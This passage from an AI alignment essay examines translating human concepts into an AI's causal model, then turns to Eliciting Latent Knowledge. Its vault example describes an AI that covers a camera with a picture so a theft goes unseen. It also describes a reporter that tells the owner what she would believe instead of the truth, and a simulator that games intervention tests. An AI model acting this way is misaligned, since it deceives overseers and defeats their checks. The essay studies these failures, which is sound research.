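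Passing the second test is limited reassurance because the test covers only interventions that the AI's model can express, such as setting its variable to Q. Moving the world from state 3 to state 4 isn't one of them, so the map passes without giving the AI any warning about the action that matters.

With more than one variable, going through a common refinement can fail the test outright. The paper gives an example that we can read as a story about a room. Let X₁ be heat from the sun, X₂ heat from a radiator, and Y the reading on a thermometer, all measured from their usual levels:

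Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

The two sources of heat and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the AI's model contains only the heat from the sun, X₁, and Y, while the person's contains only the total heat, X₁ + X₂, and Y. Neither model refines the other, because neither X₁ nor the total determines the other. The full model, with X₁, X₂ and Y, refines both.

The natural translation starts from the AI's two variables, uses the full model to estimate the radiator's heat, and adds it to the sun's. This gives an average total of (X₁ + Y) / 2, which is the right estimate for someone who is only observing. If somebody forces the thermometer to read 10, the average total heat is still 0, because a thermometer doesn't warm a room. But the translation gives 5, because it still treats the reading as evidence of heat. This is the barometer mistake again, even though each step of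 the translation is legitimate by itself.

According to the paper, there is probably no general remedy. Merging several variables into a summary makes causal sense, and so does splitting a summary into its parts. A map that does both at once is harder to interpret, because setting one of the original variables may not correspond to any sensible action on the new ones. The paper reports that, as of 2024, nobody had attempted such maps for SCMs.

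Causal abstraction can still help once designers have the common refinement. In the room example, the AI would model the radiator directly, so forcing the thermometer reading would change nothing else. The theory relates each ontology to the full model, but without that model it provides no safe way to translate directly between the two ontologies.

### Should the person revise her concept?

The remaining option is to change what the person values to fit the AI's categories. She could decide that only P is good, or that both P and Q are. Either concept would be a function of the AI's variable, so an exact map would exist. But state 3 would stop counting as good in the first case, and state 4 would start counting as good in the second, just because the AI groups them together.

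People sometimes accept changes like this, and the history of science has many examples. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, argued that terms for kinds obey a "no-overlap principle", under which two kinds can't share members unless one contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog". So when naturalists found the duck-billed platypus, they couldn't simply add an overlapping kind to the list and had to redesign part of their classification.

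Kuhn's astronomical example is the word "planet". Followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus both counted Mars as a planet, but the Ptolemaic group also counted the Sun and Moon, while the Copernican group counted the Earth instead. Kuhn concluded that nobody could use the Ptolemaic concept to express the Copernican claim that planets travel around the Sun. A historian can learn both ways of speaking, but Kuhn said this produces "bilinguals, not translators".

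An AI may be able to carry over a person's values by being bilingual, using its own concepts to predict and the person's to evaluate, without translating between them. To do this, it must make all the distinctions in a common refinement of the two sets of concepts. A bilingual astronomer does, because she can tell whether each word applies to the Sun, the Earth or Mars. An AI that can't tell state 3 from state 4 isn't bilingual in this sense, even if it uses the word "good" fluently.

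Kuhn's principle also seems to imply that when two categories overlap, one must eventually be abandoned. The philosopher Ian Hacking interpreted it that way, at least for what he called real kinds. Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, disagreed. Tapeworms and fleas are parasites, and fleas and flies are insects, but neither category includes all three. He accepted that zoologists and parasitologists can't translate one classification into the other, but argued that they don't have to choose between them.

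Hacking answered some examples of this sort. He said poisons have little in common except that they can kill people who swallow them, so "poison" isn't a real kind. Khalidi replied that parasites pass this test, because biologists have discovered things about them that weren't part of the original concept, such as the triggers that start each stage of their development. Franklin-Hall (2015) says the view that many classifications can be equally valid is broadly popular among philosophers, though few would accept every possible grouping as a natural kind.

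Khalidi's explanation is that the two classifications serve different interests. Zoologists want to know how organisms descend from each other, and parasitologists want to know how some of them live on others. When two classifications serve the same interest, one may replace the other. He thinks this is why medical categories have displaced so many folk names for diseases, since patients and doctors both want the patient to get better.

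This gives designers a reasonable test for when a revision is fair to the person. Physicians once diagnosed "dropsy", a swelling that can come from a failing heart or diseased kidneys, though a failing heart doesn't always cause it. A patient who wanted to be rid of dropsy would probably have accepted the modern categories, because they led to better treatment. But a widow who wants to keep her husband's wedding ring has no reason to accept another ring instead, even though a jeweller's system that sorts rings by metal and weight might put both in the same category. She wasn't using her category to predict what a ring would sell for.

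## Matches that hold only for some variables or situations

If a person has no good reason to revise a concept to fit an AI's categories, that concept may remain without a counterpart in the AI's model, even if most of her other concepts match well. The AI can still carry over the values that match, as long as it can identify where the match fails.

A correspondence between a person's model and an AI's can cover only some variables. For example, the person's "temperature" may have a counterpart in the AI's model while her "ghosts" have none. A correspondence can also hold only in some situations, as when a word refers to one thing in everyday use and to something else, or nothing, in other conditions. Or it can hold only for some interventions, so that the two models agree about the effects of some actions but not others.

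### Why one ghost spoils the whole map

Suppose a woman's model has the heating and temperature variables from before, plus a variable G for whether her ancestors' ghosts are content or discontented. The strict definitions require τ to be surjective, meaning that it reaches every state of her model. No accurate τ can do this, because no physical state corresponds to discontented ghosts. The strict definitions therefore leave temperature unmapped too, even if all her beliefs about heating are true.

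A constructive abstraction may ignore leftover variables in the AI's model, so that model can contain any number of things the woman has never heard of. But Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, require every variable in her coarser model, and each of its values, to have a counterpart in the AI's model.

A program that searches for a map may get around this by finding one that is worse than no map. Suppose the woman believes that nothing affects the ghosts' mood and that their mood affects nothing else. The program could then match G to whether a certain pebble on Mars lies flat side up. The pebble has two possible states, so τ is surjective. Turning it over changes nothing in the room, which is what her model predicts for a change in the ghosts' mood. The map passes every test, but an AI that used it to keep her ancestors' ghosts happy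 would try to keep the pebble in a particular position.

Many other maps would do equally well. Ten independent yes-or-no facts unrelated to the rest of her model have 1,024 combinations. Any rule that sorts these combinations into "content" and "discontented" and uses both labels passes, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ − 2 such maps.

Further beliefs about ghosts narrow the choice. If she thinks that neglecting the family shrine upsets them, the pebble no longer matches, but dust on the altar does, because neglect causes dust and wiping it away doesn't change how often she visits. If she also thinks that discontented ghosts make the family ill, the search might settle on mould, which could grow in a neglected shrine room and really make people ill. That result is less absurd, since removing the mould would protect her family, but keeping her relatives healthy is different from making her ancestors content,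 which is what she wanted.

### Leaving the ghosts out

Designers can avoid both problems by requiring a match only for a chosen set of the person's variables. They first project her model onto that set, an operation that Xia and Bareinboim take from earlier work. Projection removes each variable outside the set and builds its effects into the rules for the variables that depended on it. Only the smaller model then has to be an abstraction of the AI's.

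If G affects nothing, removing it leaves the other rules unchanged, and temperature maps normally. But suppose she believes that offerings please the ghosts and that pleased ghosts send good harvests. The projected model then has an arrow straight from offerings to the harvest, which is still false. Designers would have to allow for this belief as they would for a mistake about heating. Her word "harvest" would still refer to the actual harvest.

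Removing a variable can also prevent the AI from using the utility function to compare options. If u is the sum of a harvest term and a ghost term, the AI can still evaluate the harvest term alone. But suppose a good harvest is worth 10 to her if the ghosts are content and 2 if they aren't, while a new roof is worth 6 either way. If the AI can provide only one, it can't tell which she would prefer. A partial map is therefore enough only when the missing variables don't change how much the others are worth.

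Knowing in advance which concepts will match would help. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove a guarantee that can hold for some concepts even when it fails for others. In their setting, an unknown function f turns hidden concepts z into an observation x = f(z), and each observation has class labels. For example, the class "shark" has the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and "turtle" has "shell" and "ocean". Two learners could fit the same pictures equally well but mix these concepts differently.

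Comparing two classes separates the concepts unique to each. A learner's version of "shell" won't vary with any of the shark's concepts. This isn't guaranteed for "ocean", which the classes share, and the learner may blend "predator" with "sleek body". To separate all the concepts that depend on class, the learner needs more varied classes. If every breed of dog barks and is furry, comparing breeds can't separate barking from furriness. The method found separate concepts for sleeve length and shoulder width in pictures of clothes, but some concepts in photographs of faces stayed entangled.

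This is a real gain, because earlier guarantees of this kind usually required their assumptions to hold for every concept at once. But Zheng and colleagues still assume that the observations determine the concepts, and that class-dependent concepts are independent of each other once the class is known. The first assumption is reasonable for a shell in a photograph, but may fail for a stranger's private grief.

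### Words that refer only some of the time

A concept can have a good counterpart in ordinary conditions and lose it in extreme ones. Newton's momentum is mass times velocity, while in relativity it is

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For a rifle bullet at 1,000 metres per second, the two formulas differ by about 6 parts in a trillion. At a tenth of the speed of light, the Newtonian formula is off by 0.5 percent. At nine tenths, the relativistic momentum is 2.29 times the Newtonian figure.

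This map's error is more informative when given with the range where it applies, such as 0.5 percent for speeds up to a tenth of the speed of light. A worst-case error over all speeds would make the map look useless, because the discrepancy grows without limit as the speed approaches c.

Beyond that range, the meaning of the old concept is no longer clear. In Newton's physics, momentum is mass times velocity, and its total is conserved in a collision. At nine tenths of the speed of light, mass times velocity is no longer conserved, but relativistic momentum is. Somebody who cared about momentum could have meant either mass times velocity or the conserved quantity, and at low speeds she never had to choose. Many things people value may be like this. Before there were mechanical ventilators, "alive" could mean having a heartbeat or having a working brain, and the difference seldom mattered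 for long.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher described a phrase whose reference changes from one use to the next. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. When Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned unusually well, he took it to be air without phlogiston and called it "dephlogisticated air". Kitcher argued that the phrase referred to oxygen when Priestley used it for the gas he had made and breathed, but to nothing when he used it for whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

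A map for values could depend on the occasion in the same way. A patient who wanted dephlogisticated air to ease her breathing wanted oxygen, which an AI could have supplied, but a chemist who wanted to extract the phlogiston from charcoal wanted something impossible. The woman's talk of ghosts may also refer to something real only in some cases. If she wants the ghosts to stop knocking at night and the noise comes from the pipes, a plumber can help. But her wish for her ancestors to be content doesn't correspond to anything like the pipes. To tell these cases apart, the AI has to work out what prompted her to speak, which it can't learn from a list that gives each of her words a single translation.

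### Different causal models for different inputs

A neural network may also fit one causal model on some inputs and a different one on others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to evaluate logical expressions with two true-or-false values. There were 64 possible inputs. Each candidate causal model had one intermediate variable, such as the first value after applying any "not" in front of it. They tested the candidates with interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's internal state with its value on another input.

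An average score on such tests is hard to interpret. If 70 percent of the replacements have the predicted effect, the causal model might be right about most inputs or misleading about all of them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore looked for the largest set of inputs on which every replacement had the predicted effect. Pîslar and colleagues thought this too rigid, because a single failure breaks the match. They divided the inputs among several causal models and chose in advance how many failures to tolerate. They assigned any remaining inputs to a trivial model, which leaves the steps between input and output unspecified.

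When no replacements were allowed to fail, each single model covered at most half of the inputs in the tenth of the network's twelve layers. One combination of two models covered 75 percent, and another covered 88 percent. When the researchers allowed a fifth of the replacements to fail, each single model and each combination covered every input, so the difference was no longer visible. Combinations also did better than single models under strict standards on a second task, adding three numbers.

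This suggests that a map for "happy" might reasonably use one part of an AI's state in some situations and another part in others, and be explicitly left blank where neither works. But Pîslar and colleagues found their sets by testing every pair of inputs, which means 2,016 pairs for 64 inputs. Nobody could test every pair of inputs a general AI might encounter. The result is also a list of inputs rather than a rule, so it wouldn't show where a new input belongs. And because the method picks the inputs on which each model succeeded, the match may look better than it would on new inputs.

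### Actions that a coarse model can't tell apart

Two models can agree about one causal effect without agreeing about others. Researchers have relaxed the definition of abstraction to allow this, so designers can describe a match by listing the questions the coarse model answers correctly. The match fails for some questions when a coarse variable merges values that have different effects, as total cholesterol does. Xia and Bareinboim call the rule against such merging the "abstract invariance condition". They say people who use abstractions generally assume it holds but can seldom check, because they don't have the true detailed model.

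In their example, two insurance companies offer three plans. The person's model distinguishes only cheap plans from expensive ones.

| | Cheap plan 1 | Cheap plan 2 | Expensive plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the insurer approves a claim | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| How often company A offers it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| How often company B offers it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The intervention do(plan = cheap) has no definite effect, because the chance of approval is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on which cheap plan is offered. Xia and Bareinboim solve this with a projected abstraction, which keeps the coarse variable and treats the lost detail as noise. The intervention then means choosing between the cheap plans at random, with the probabilities that the company's usual behaviour implies. Company A offers plan 1 in 80% of the cases where it offers a cheap plan, so the chance of approval under this intervention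 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For company B, the chance is 0.26.

A coarse model built this way provably agrees with the detailed one on every question the coarse model can express, including questions about what would have happened otherwise. The coarse graph needs an extra arrow from the company to the approval, because knowing the company now helps predict which cheap plan somebody has. In a test with coloured images of digits, a program that used the graph without this arrow failed to learn the right answer even with more data, but its error kept falling when the arrow was included.

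When used to carry a person's values into the AI's model, a projected abstraction has the same weakness as a probabilistic map, since 0.74 describes only what company A usually does. If an AI always picks plan 2 because it costs slightly less, the woman's claims will succeed 10 percent of the time. The AI can avoid this by predicting the result of the actual plan in its own model and applying u to whether the insurer approves her claim. That doesn't work when the merged variable is what she values. If "happy" covers both happiness from a drug and happiness from reconciling with a friend, a projected abstraction averages over the ways people usually become happy, and the AI can still choose the drug every time.

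### What should an AI do outside the match?

Sometimes a choice depends on something the map doesn't cover. Using the nearest match is dangerous because it treats mould or a pebble as if it were a ghost. Returning an error, as Wentworth proposes, is safer because an AI might act on an incorrect match without anyone noticing.

Demski also wants an AI to fail gracefully when no translation is good, rather than settle for the best one available. But he would prefer this to follow from how designers define the AI's aim, without an extra rule for failures. He thinks what the AI should do in that case depends on what the person would endorse.

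In the ghost example, an error by itself isn't enough, because it doesn't show what the person would still value if there are no ghosts. An AI that finds no counterpart for "the ghosts are content" might drop that term from u and clear away the shrine to make room for a desk. A commenter on one of Demski's posts pointed out that if there are no ghosts, something else must explain why a person lights incense for them. She may like incense or want to fit in with people around her, and some of these explanations may be things she values. Demski also suggested that she might keep a more abstract idea of pleasing her ancestors without believing they are still around.

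The two proposals seem to me mostly complementary. An AI has to notice a problem before it can consult the woman about her ghosts, and once it has noticed, it still has to work out what to do. But Demski is right that even what counts as an error depends on the person. A 0.5 percent error in momentum is fine for someone designing a train but not for someone testing relativity.

Wentworth mentions partially ordered preferences as one useful addition but doesn't say how they would work. For example, the AI could keep several maps that fit equally well and prefer one plan to another only if it ranks higher under every map.

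| Plan | Utility under map 1 | Utility under map 2 | Utility under map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the roof | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Repaint the house | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Replace the shrine | 20 | 1 | 6 |

The AI can choose the roof over the paint without asking. Replacing the shrine has the highest average, 9 against 8 for the roof, but it ranks below the roof on two maps, so the AI should ask first. In an emergency, there may be nobody to ask, and every option, including waiting, may be worse than another on some map. The rule then doesn't determine which option to choose, but the AI still has to choose one.

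### Can the AI find the boundary itself?

An AI that uses relativity can calculate the error in Newtonian momentum at any speed and warn the person before the error matters. This works because the AI's model contains the more accurate relativistic formula and the AI also knows the person's Newtonian one.

More generally, the AI can apply τ to its own predictions and compare the results with the person's predictions. If they differ, either the map has stopped working or the person has a false belief, and the comparison doesn't show which. The map may be wrong even if they agree. For example, the pebble on Mars never produces a false prediction, because the woman's model predicts nothing about the ghosts' mood.

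Comparing many maps would reveal the problem with the pebble. All the maps from those ten unrelated facts fit her beliefs, but they give different answers about whether the ghosts are content at any given moment. If equally good maps keep giving different answers about a variable, that variable probably has no settled counterpart. The same method works for momentum, where the two formulas give nearly the same value for a bullet but different values near the speed of light. The AI has to look for maps that differ from each other, though. If it stops at the first good fit, it won't find these differences.

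A boundary that depends on a distinction the AI doesn't make is harder to find. In the earlier example with six states, the AI's category Q covered state 3, which was good, and state 4, which was bad. If every case of Q so far has been state 3, every map that fits the evidence will count Q as good. If the AI then tries something new that leads to state 4, its variable will still have the value Q, and all the maps will still agree that the result is good.

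The AI may at least be able to recognise that the action is new and ask somebody to check the result before repeating it. Most new actions are harmless, so this would produce many false alarms. And the check would catch the mistake only if the person could see the difference between state 3 and state 4.

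## Does the map report the world or only what a human would believe?

When an AI asks someone to check a result, it learns what she believes, which may be wrong. Similarly, a map from the AI's model to hers might report her mistaken belief instead of the AI's own estimate when appearances would fool her. Nobody would notice the difference as long as appearances are accurate.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explored this problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI to report what it knows about things people can't observe.

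### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond, and the owner watches the room through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly. Most of the sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow. One might put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens while a thief takes the real one, and she would rate the predicted video as highly as if the diamond were safe.

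The predictor has to represent the picture in some way to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft. The owner therefore wants a reporter, a second program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers her questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that the AI and the owner reason with Bayes nets. The AI's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while hers has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". A direct translator finds the diamond among the AI's variables and works out which of her values applies. A human simulator carries over only the video and the actions, then fills in the rest of her variables with whatever she would conclude from them. Both are maps from the AI's net to hers, and *Prizes for ELK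 proposals* warns that a search for any such map may find the simulator.

### What the simulator gets wrong

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a thief takes the diamond, and that a thief hides the theft from the camera 5 percent of the time. A diamond that is in the room always appears on the screen. If she sees a diamond, the probability that it has gone is

P(gone | shown) = (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0005

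or about 0.05 percent. The simulator gives this answer whenever the screen shows a diamond, even if the AI knows that the diamond has gone. In that case, the translator gives 100 percent.

The owner's reasoning is sound, given what she can see. On ordinary days when the screen shows the diamond, it would be missing from the room only about one time in 2,000. But the simulator's answers become dangerous when an AI uses them to choose its actions.

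Suppose the AI's best plan for guarding the diamond leaves a 1 percent chance of theft. The chance the simulator reports for this plan, averaged over what the screen might show, is also 1 percent. Another plan covers the lens with a picture, in a way the owner can't detect from the list of actions. The screen then always shows a diamond, so the simulator always reports a 0.05 percent chance of theft. An AI that picks the plan with the lowest reported chance will cover the lens, even if nothing protects the diamond.

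Ordinary training data won't correct this. In 10,000 days with these probabilities, thieves take the diamond on about 100 and hide the theft on about 5 of those. If the owner labels each day by watching the video, she gets those 5 wrong. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 9,995. Without those 5 days, both would match every label.

### Do interventions tell the two maps apart?

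Causal abstraction ruled out the barometer's needle by requiring a map to get the effects of interventions right. It can rule out the simulator too, but only if some of the listed interventions fool the owner.

In one example, both models have three variables: whether the diamond is in the room, whether a picture covers the lens, and what the screen shows. The two maps, the translator and the simulator, both copy the picture and screen variables. For the diamond variable, the translator copies the AI's value, and the simulator sets it to "in the room" exactly when the screen shows a diamond.

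| What the testers do | Screen shows | Translator | Simulator | Owner's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | Diamond | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| Remove the diamond | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Remove the diamond and cover the lens | Diamond | Gone | In the room | Gone |

A picture placed over the lens may fool the owner, but she doesn't think that putting one up brings a diamond back, so her model has no arrow from the picture to the diamond. Under the simulator, covering the lens changes "gone" to "in the room", so the diagram doesn't commute. Both maps would pass a test that left out this intervention.

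The strict definitions also reject this simulator because it isn't surjective. It never produces the state in which the diamond is gone but the screen still shows it. However, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a simulator that could produce it. This simulator uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider consistent with the video. With the owner's probabilities, it would answer "gone" on about one in 2,000 of the days when the screen shows a diamond, but those days would be unrelated to the actual thefts. The same trick defeats a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary when the video stays the same.

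Covering the lens is a useful test only because the testers know where the diamond is. Whenever an intervention fools the owner, someone else has to know the true value of the latent variable. This is easy with a diamond, because a tester can keep it herself. For happiness, volunteers could hide their moods from observers and tell the testers how they felt. But some people never tell anyone about their grief, and others misjudge their own feelings, so the test would leave out some of the cases that matter most.

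### Tricks that nobody can think of

Christiano and colleagues considered using such tests for training. One person operates the vault and tries to fool another, then labels the result herself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, but the observer checks only three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer.

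A better simulator could check all 100. It would match every label the operator can produce, and so pass every row that people know how to add to the table, because the operator is also limited to tricks that people can think of. It would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

AI assistants could help people understand more and so invent harder tests. But training neural networks may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a program that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. People's understanding would then lag behind what the predictor had learned unless they put much more resources into explanation.

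People could instead search for the changes to their own Bayes net that gave the best predictions, and adopt those. But the best net may contain no variable for "diamond", which brings back the ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether that mismatch made up 50 or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

### Interventions inside the predictor

People can't act out every trick in a real vault, but they might intervene in the predictor's internal state. Demski proposed this in a contest that the Alignment Research Center held after the report. A person chooses a question and an answer different from the reporter's, such as "the diamond has gone". A program looks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer, then recomputes everything later in the prediction. The reporter answers further questions about the changed prediction,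 and a person judges whether the answers are plausible. This is close to a test of causal abstraction, with the reporter as τ.

A simulator can pass without reporting the world if it uses one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. When the signal looks normal, it answers as the owner would. When somebody has altered the signal, it treats the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond has gone", and answers as the owner would if asked to imagine that. The search selects a change to the signal because it is smaller than rearranging the predictor's whole representation of the room. The answers seem plausible because they are what a person would expect.

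The test would be safer if each answer depended on a small, fixed part of the predictor, because designers would know where to intervene. But a predictor might instead keep a list of facts in some internal language, with each fact stored wherever there was room.

The underlying weakness is that the reporter helps define the interventions that test it. The reporter has no such role when a tester actually removes the diamond. Real interventions are therefore better evidence, but people can carry out far fewer of them.

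### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about part of this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with variables for an agent's decisions and utility. They call an agent robustly capable on a set of conditions if it chooses the best policy under each of them.

When someone asks about a variable Y, the agent answers with a value y. The answer is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if the agent considers no other value more likely, given what it observes:

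P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every value y′

where P_A stands for the agent's own probabilities. In one of their examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. If she repeats their call and they were wrong, her answer is honest but not truthful. If she wrongly suspects accurate linesmen of taking bribes, she may sincerely overrule them, which is also honest and untruthful.

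This definition covers only the agent's best guess. Under it, an AI that sees a 40 percent chance that the diamond was stolen is still honest when it answers that the diamond is in the room. To calculate expected utility, the owner would also need to know the probability of theft.

Friedl and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest policies are the truthful ones. The proof uses earlier theorems showing that capable agents learn causal models of their environments. The result suggests training honesty by rewarding true answers, but this requires someone to judge which answers are true.

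By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes "learnable" mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The owner's 5 mislabelled days are an example, if the AI can tell both that the diamond has gone and that she won't notice. The AI must then answer "in the room" to get the highest score.

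Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. If the owner pressed the wrong button on 1 percent of days, and the AI couldn't predict which days, its best guess about her label would still be the correct label.

Theorem 5.2 applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. Rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then favour the same policies throughout training. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

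A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either of them. The theorem assumes indifference between an honest agent and a simulator that score equally well, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. The theorem doesn't show that the strategy is more likely to produce the simulator.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But when two agents behave identically in training, a training method can still find one more easily than the other. A strategy that rewards only behaviour might therefore favour honesty, though developers would need evidence that theirs did.

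Proper scoring rules are a partial remedy for dishonest forecasts. Under them, a forecaster expects to score best by reporting her real probabilities. But somebody has to learn the actual outcome to score the forecast, and the owner can't do that when the theft stays hidden. ELK also requires honest answers after training, when nobody rewards each one.

### When the variables differ as well

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of these variables. This removes the ontology problem, since the correct map matches each variable to itself. Even then, training may produce the simulator. Designers who solved the ontology problem would still have to make sure the AI used the right map.

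The paper leaves open how to answer honestly about a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model. Suppose, for example, that people explain flu by miasma, or bad air, while an AI explains it by viruses. If ten people at a party catch flu, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people call miasma. But if a poisoner targeted everyone on the guest list, they think the AI should say there was no miasma, even though people might infer it.

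So translating and simulating can differ even when the human's concept is mistaken. The poisoned guests fit the human evidence for miasma, but not the process that usually produces that evidence. However, Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure of ELK, because the concept is too flawed to give definite answers. They restrict the problem to questions that would have an unambiguous answer for someone who knew what was happening.

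### Can designers penalise the simulator?

If two reporters give the same answers in training, designers can still compare how they work. Christiano and colleagues tried several penalties that might favour the translator.

One way to favor a translator over a simulator is to penalize complexity. A simulator has to contain the owner's whole model, but a translator that answers only one question needs just the relevant definition in the AI's terms. But the translator may grow with the AI's model, while the simulator's size depends only on the owner's. If the definition has to describe people in a room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, it could become longer than a full description of how the owner thinks.

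A penalty on computing time might work better. The simulator must reason through the owner's model each time, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even the lookup may be slow, so designers would need training cases that are hard for the simulator but easy for the translator. An encrypted message wouldn't help, because neither reporter could decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that well-chosen cases would make the penalty work.

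Designers could also penalise a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished the video, but this would not always favour the translator. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed what the owner will see. But suppose a robber first covers the lens, and will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. The owner will then believe the diamond is safe whether or not he takes it, so the simulator can answer before the translator.

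Another possibility is to compare answers across similar cases. In an example from the contest, a robber raises a screen that shows a film of the room. He takes one second to raise it the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. The tenth attempt takes about 0.002 seconds and happens between two frames of the video. The simulator answers "gone" for the first nine attempts and "in the room" for the tenth, although the robbery has hardly changed.

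A penalty on sudden jumps would catch this if similar robberies have similar internal states in the predictor, but they might not. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" changes the state only slightly but reverses the fact, so an honest translator has to reverse its answer too. Christiano and colleagues suspect that for any set of consistency checks people can apply, some false story will pass. Otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth.

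These counterexamples show that training could produce a simulator, not that it usually would. This was deliberate, because in the report's research method a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" looks for any plausible case in which it fails. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that some strategy could survive this test.

One objection is that a worst-case standard can be too pessimistic to be useful. Mathematicians have proved that no learning method does well on every possible problem, yet machine learning works because real problems have a lot of structure. Translation might also turn out to be easy in practice. The comparison is weakened, however, because people can check whether a program recognises cats but can't check a reporter's answers about things nobody can see. A reporter that gets those answers wrong will appear to have as good a record as a reporter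 that gets them right.

### How far should a map extend a concept?

A different argument against automatic methods starts by supposing that one works. The method is given a yes-or-no question and a set of easy cases that people can label with certainty. It finds a reporter that never answers "yes" wrongly and that answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set. Designers add that case to the set and run the method again. A combined reporter that answers "yes" whenever any individual reporter does also never answers "yes" wrongly. If the method can always find another such case, the process can stop only when the combined reporter answers "yes" in every case where "yes" is correct.

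Some of those cases would stretch the concept beyond anything people have considered. Suppose the question is whether a pet dog is healthy, and a surgical robot can turn the dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Whether the change matters depends on what people value about dogs and diamonds. The easy cases contained only plain facts, so it is hard to see how the method could have learned what people value from them. Deciding when to stop extending the concept seems to require the same knowledge.

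This doesn't prove impossibility. The reporters could keep improving without ever covering every case. If they covered 10 percent of cases in the first round, 5 percent more in the second, 2.5 percent in the third and so on, they would never get past 20 percent. Designers also probably couldn't always find a predictor that did the right calculations for stranger and stranger cases.

A reporter could answer "unclear" about the mirror-image dog, and an AI that looked only for plans with a clear "yes" would then avoid the operation. But the reporter would have to recognise the case as unclear even when the dog's owner might not, because somebody who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would probably call the dog healthy.

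The argument is therefore weak against a reporter that only has to detect hidden thefts. A diamond in a robber's bag is plainly not in the vault, and the reporter can determine this without knowing the owner's deeper values. Happiness is more like the health of the dog, because an AI could produce mental states that nobody was thinking of when they learned the word "happiness".

### Reading beliefs from a network's internal state

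Researchers can train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from a network's internal state, instead of asking the AI for an answer. A probe doesn't rely on the network's output, but it can have the same ambiguity as a reporter. The network may represent both "the diamond has gone" and "the owner will think the diamond has gone". If the two always agree in the training cases, the probe could use either.

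*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) addressed part of this problem with language models trained to make errors. Researchers know the right answers, so they can compare a probe's answer with the truth and with the model's output. If the probe is right when the output is wrong, it isn't just predicting that output.

Friedl and colleagues suggest using models with hidden knowledge to stress-test such methods. They also cite activation oracles, a 2025 approach that trains language models to explain other models' internal states. An oracle could put a finding into words, which a simple probe can't. But if its training answers come from people, it may also learn to give the explanation people would expect.

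Experiments with deliberate errors are an easier test than the vault, because people know the correct answers. A probe could score well by predicting what a well-informed person would say, just as the better simulator did well by checking all 100 weaknesses. A harder test would hide some information from the people who label the training cases. For example, testers could put a scale under the diamond and keep its readings secret. They would train a probe on labels from people who saw only the video, then compare its answers with the scale's readings on days when a picture covered the camera lens. If the answers matched the readings, the probe would be tracking the diamond rather than the owner's beliefs, at least for thefts that the scale can detect.

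## Do human-readable causal models describe trained networks?

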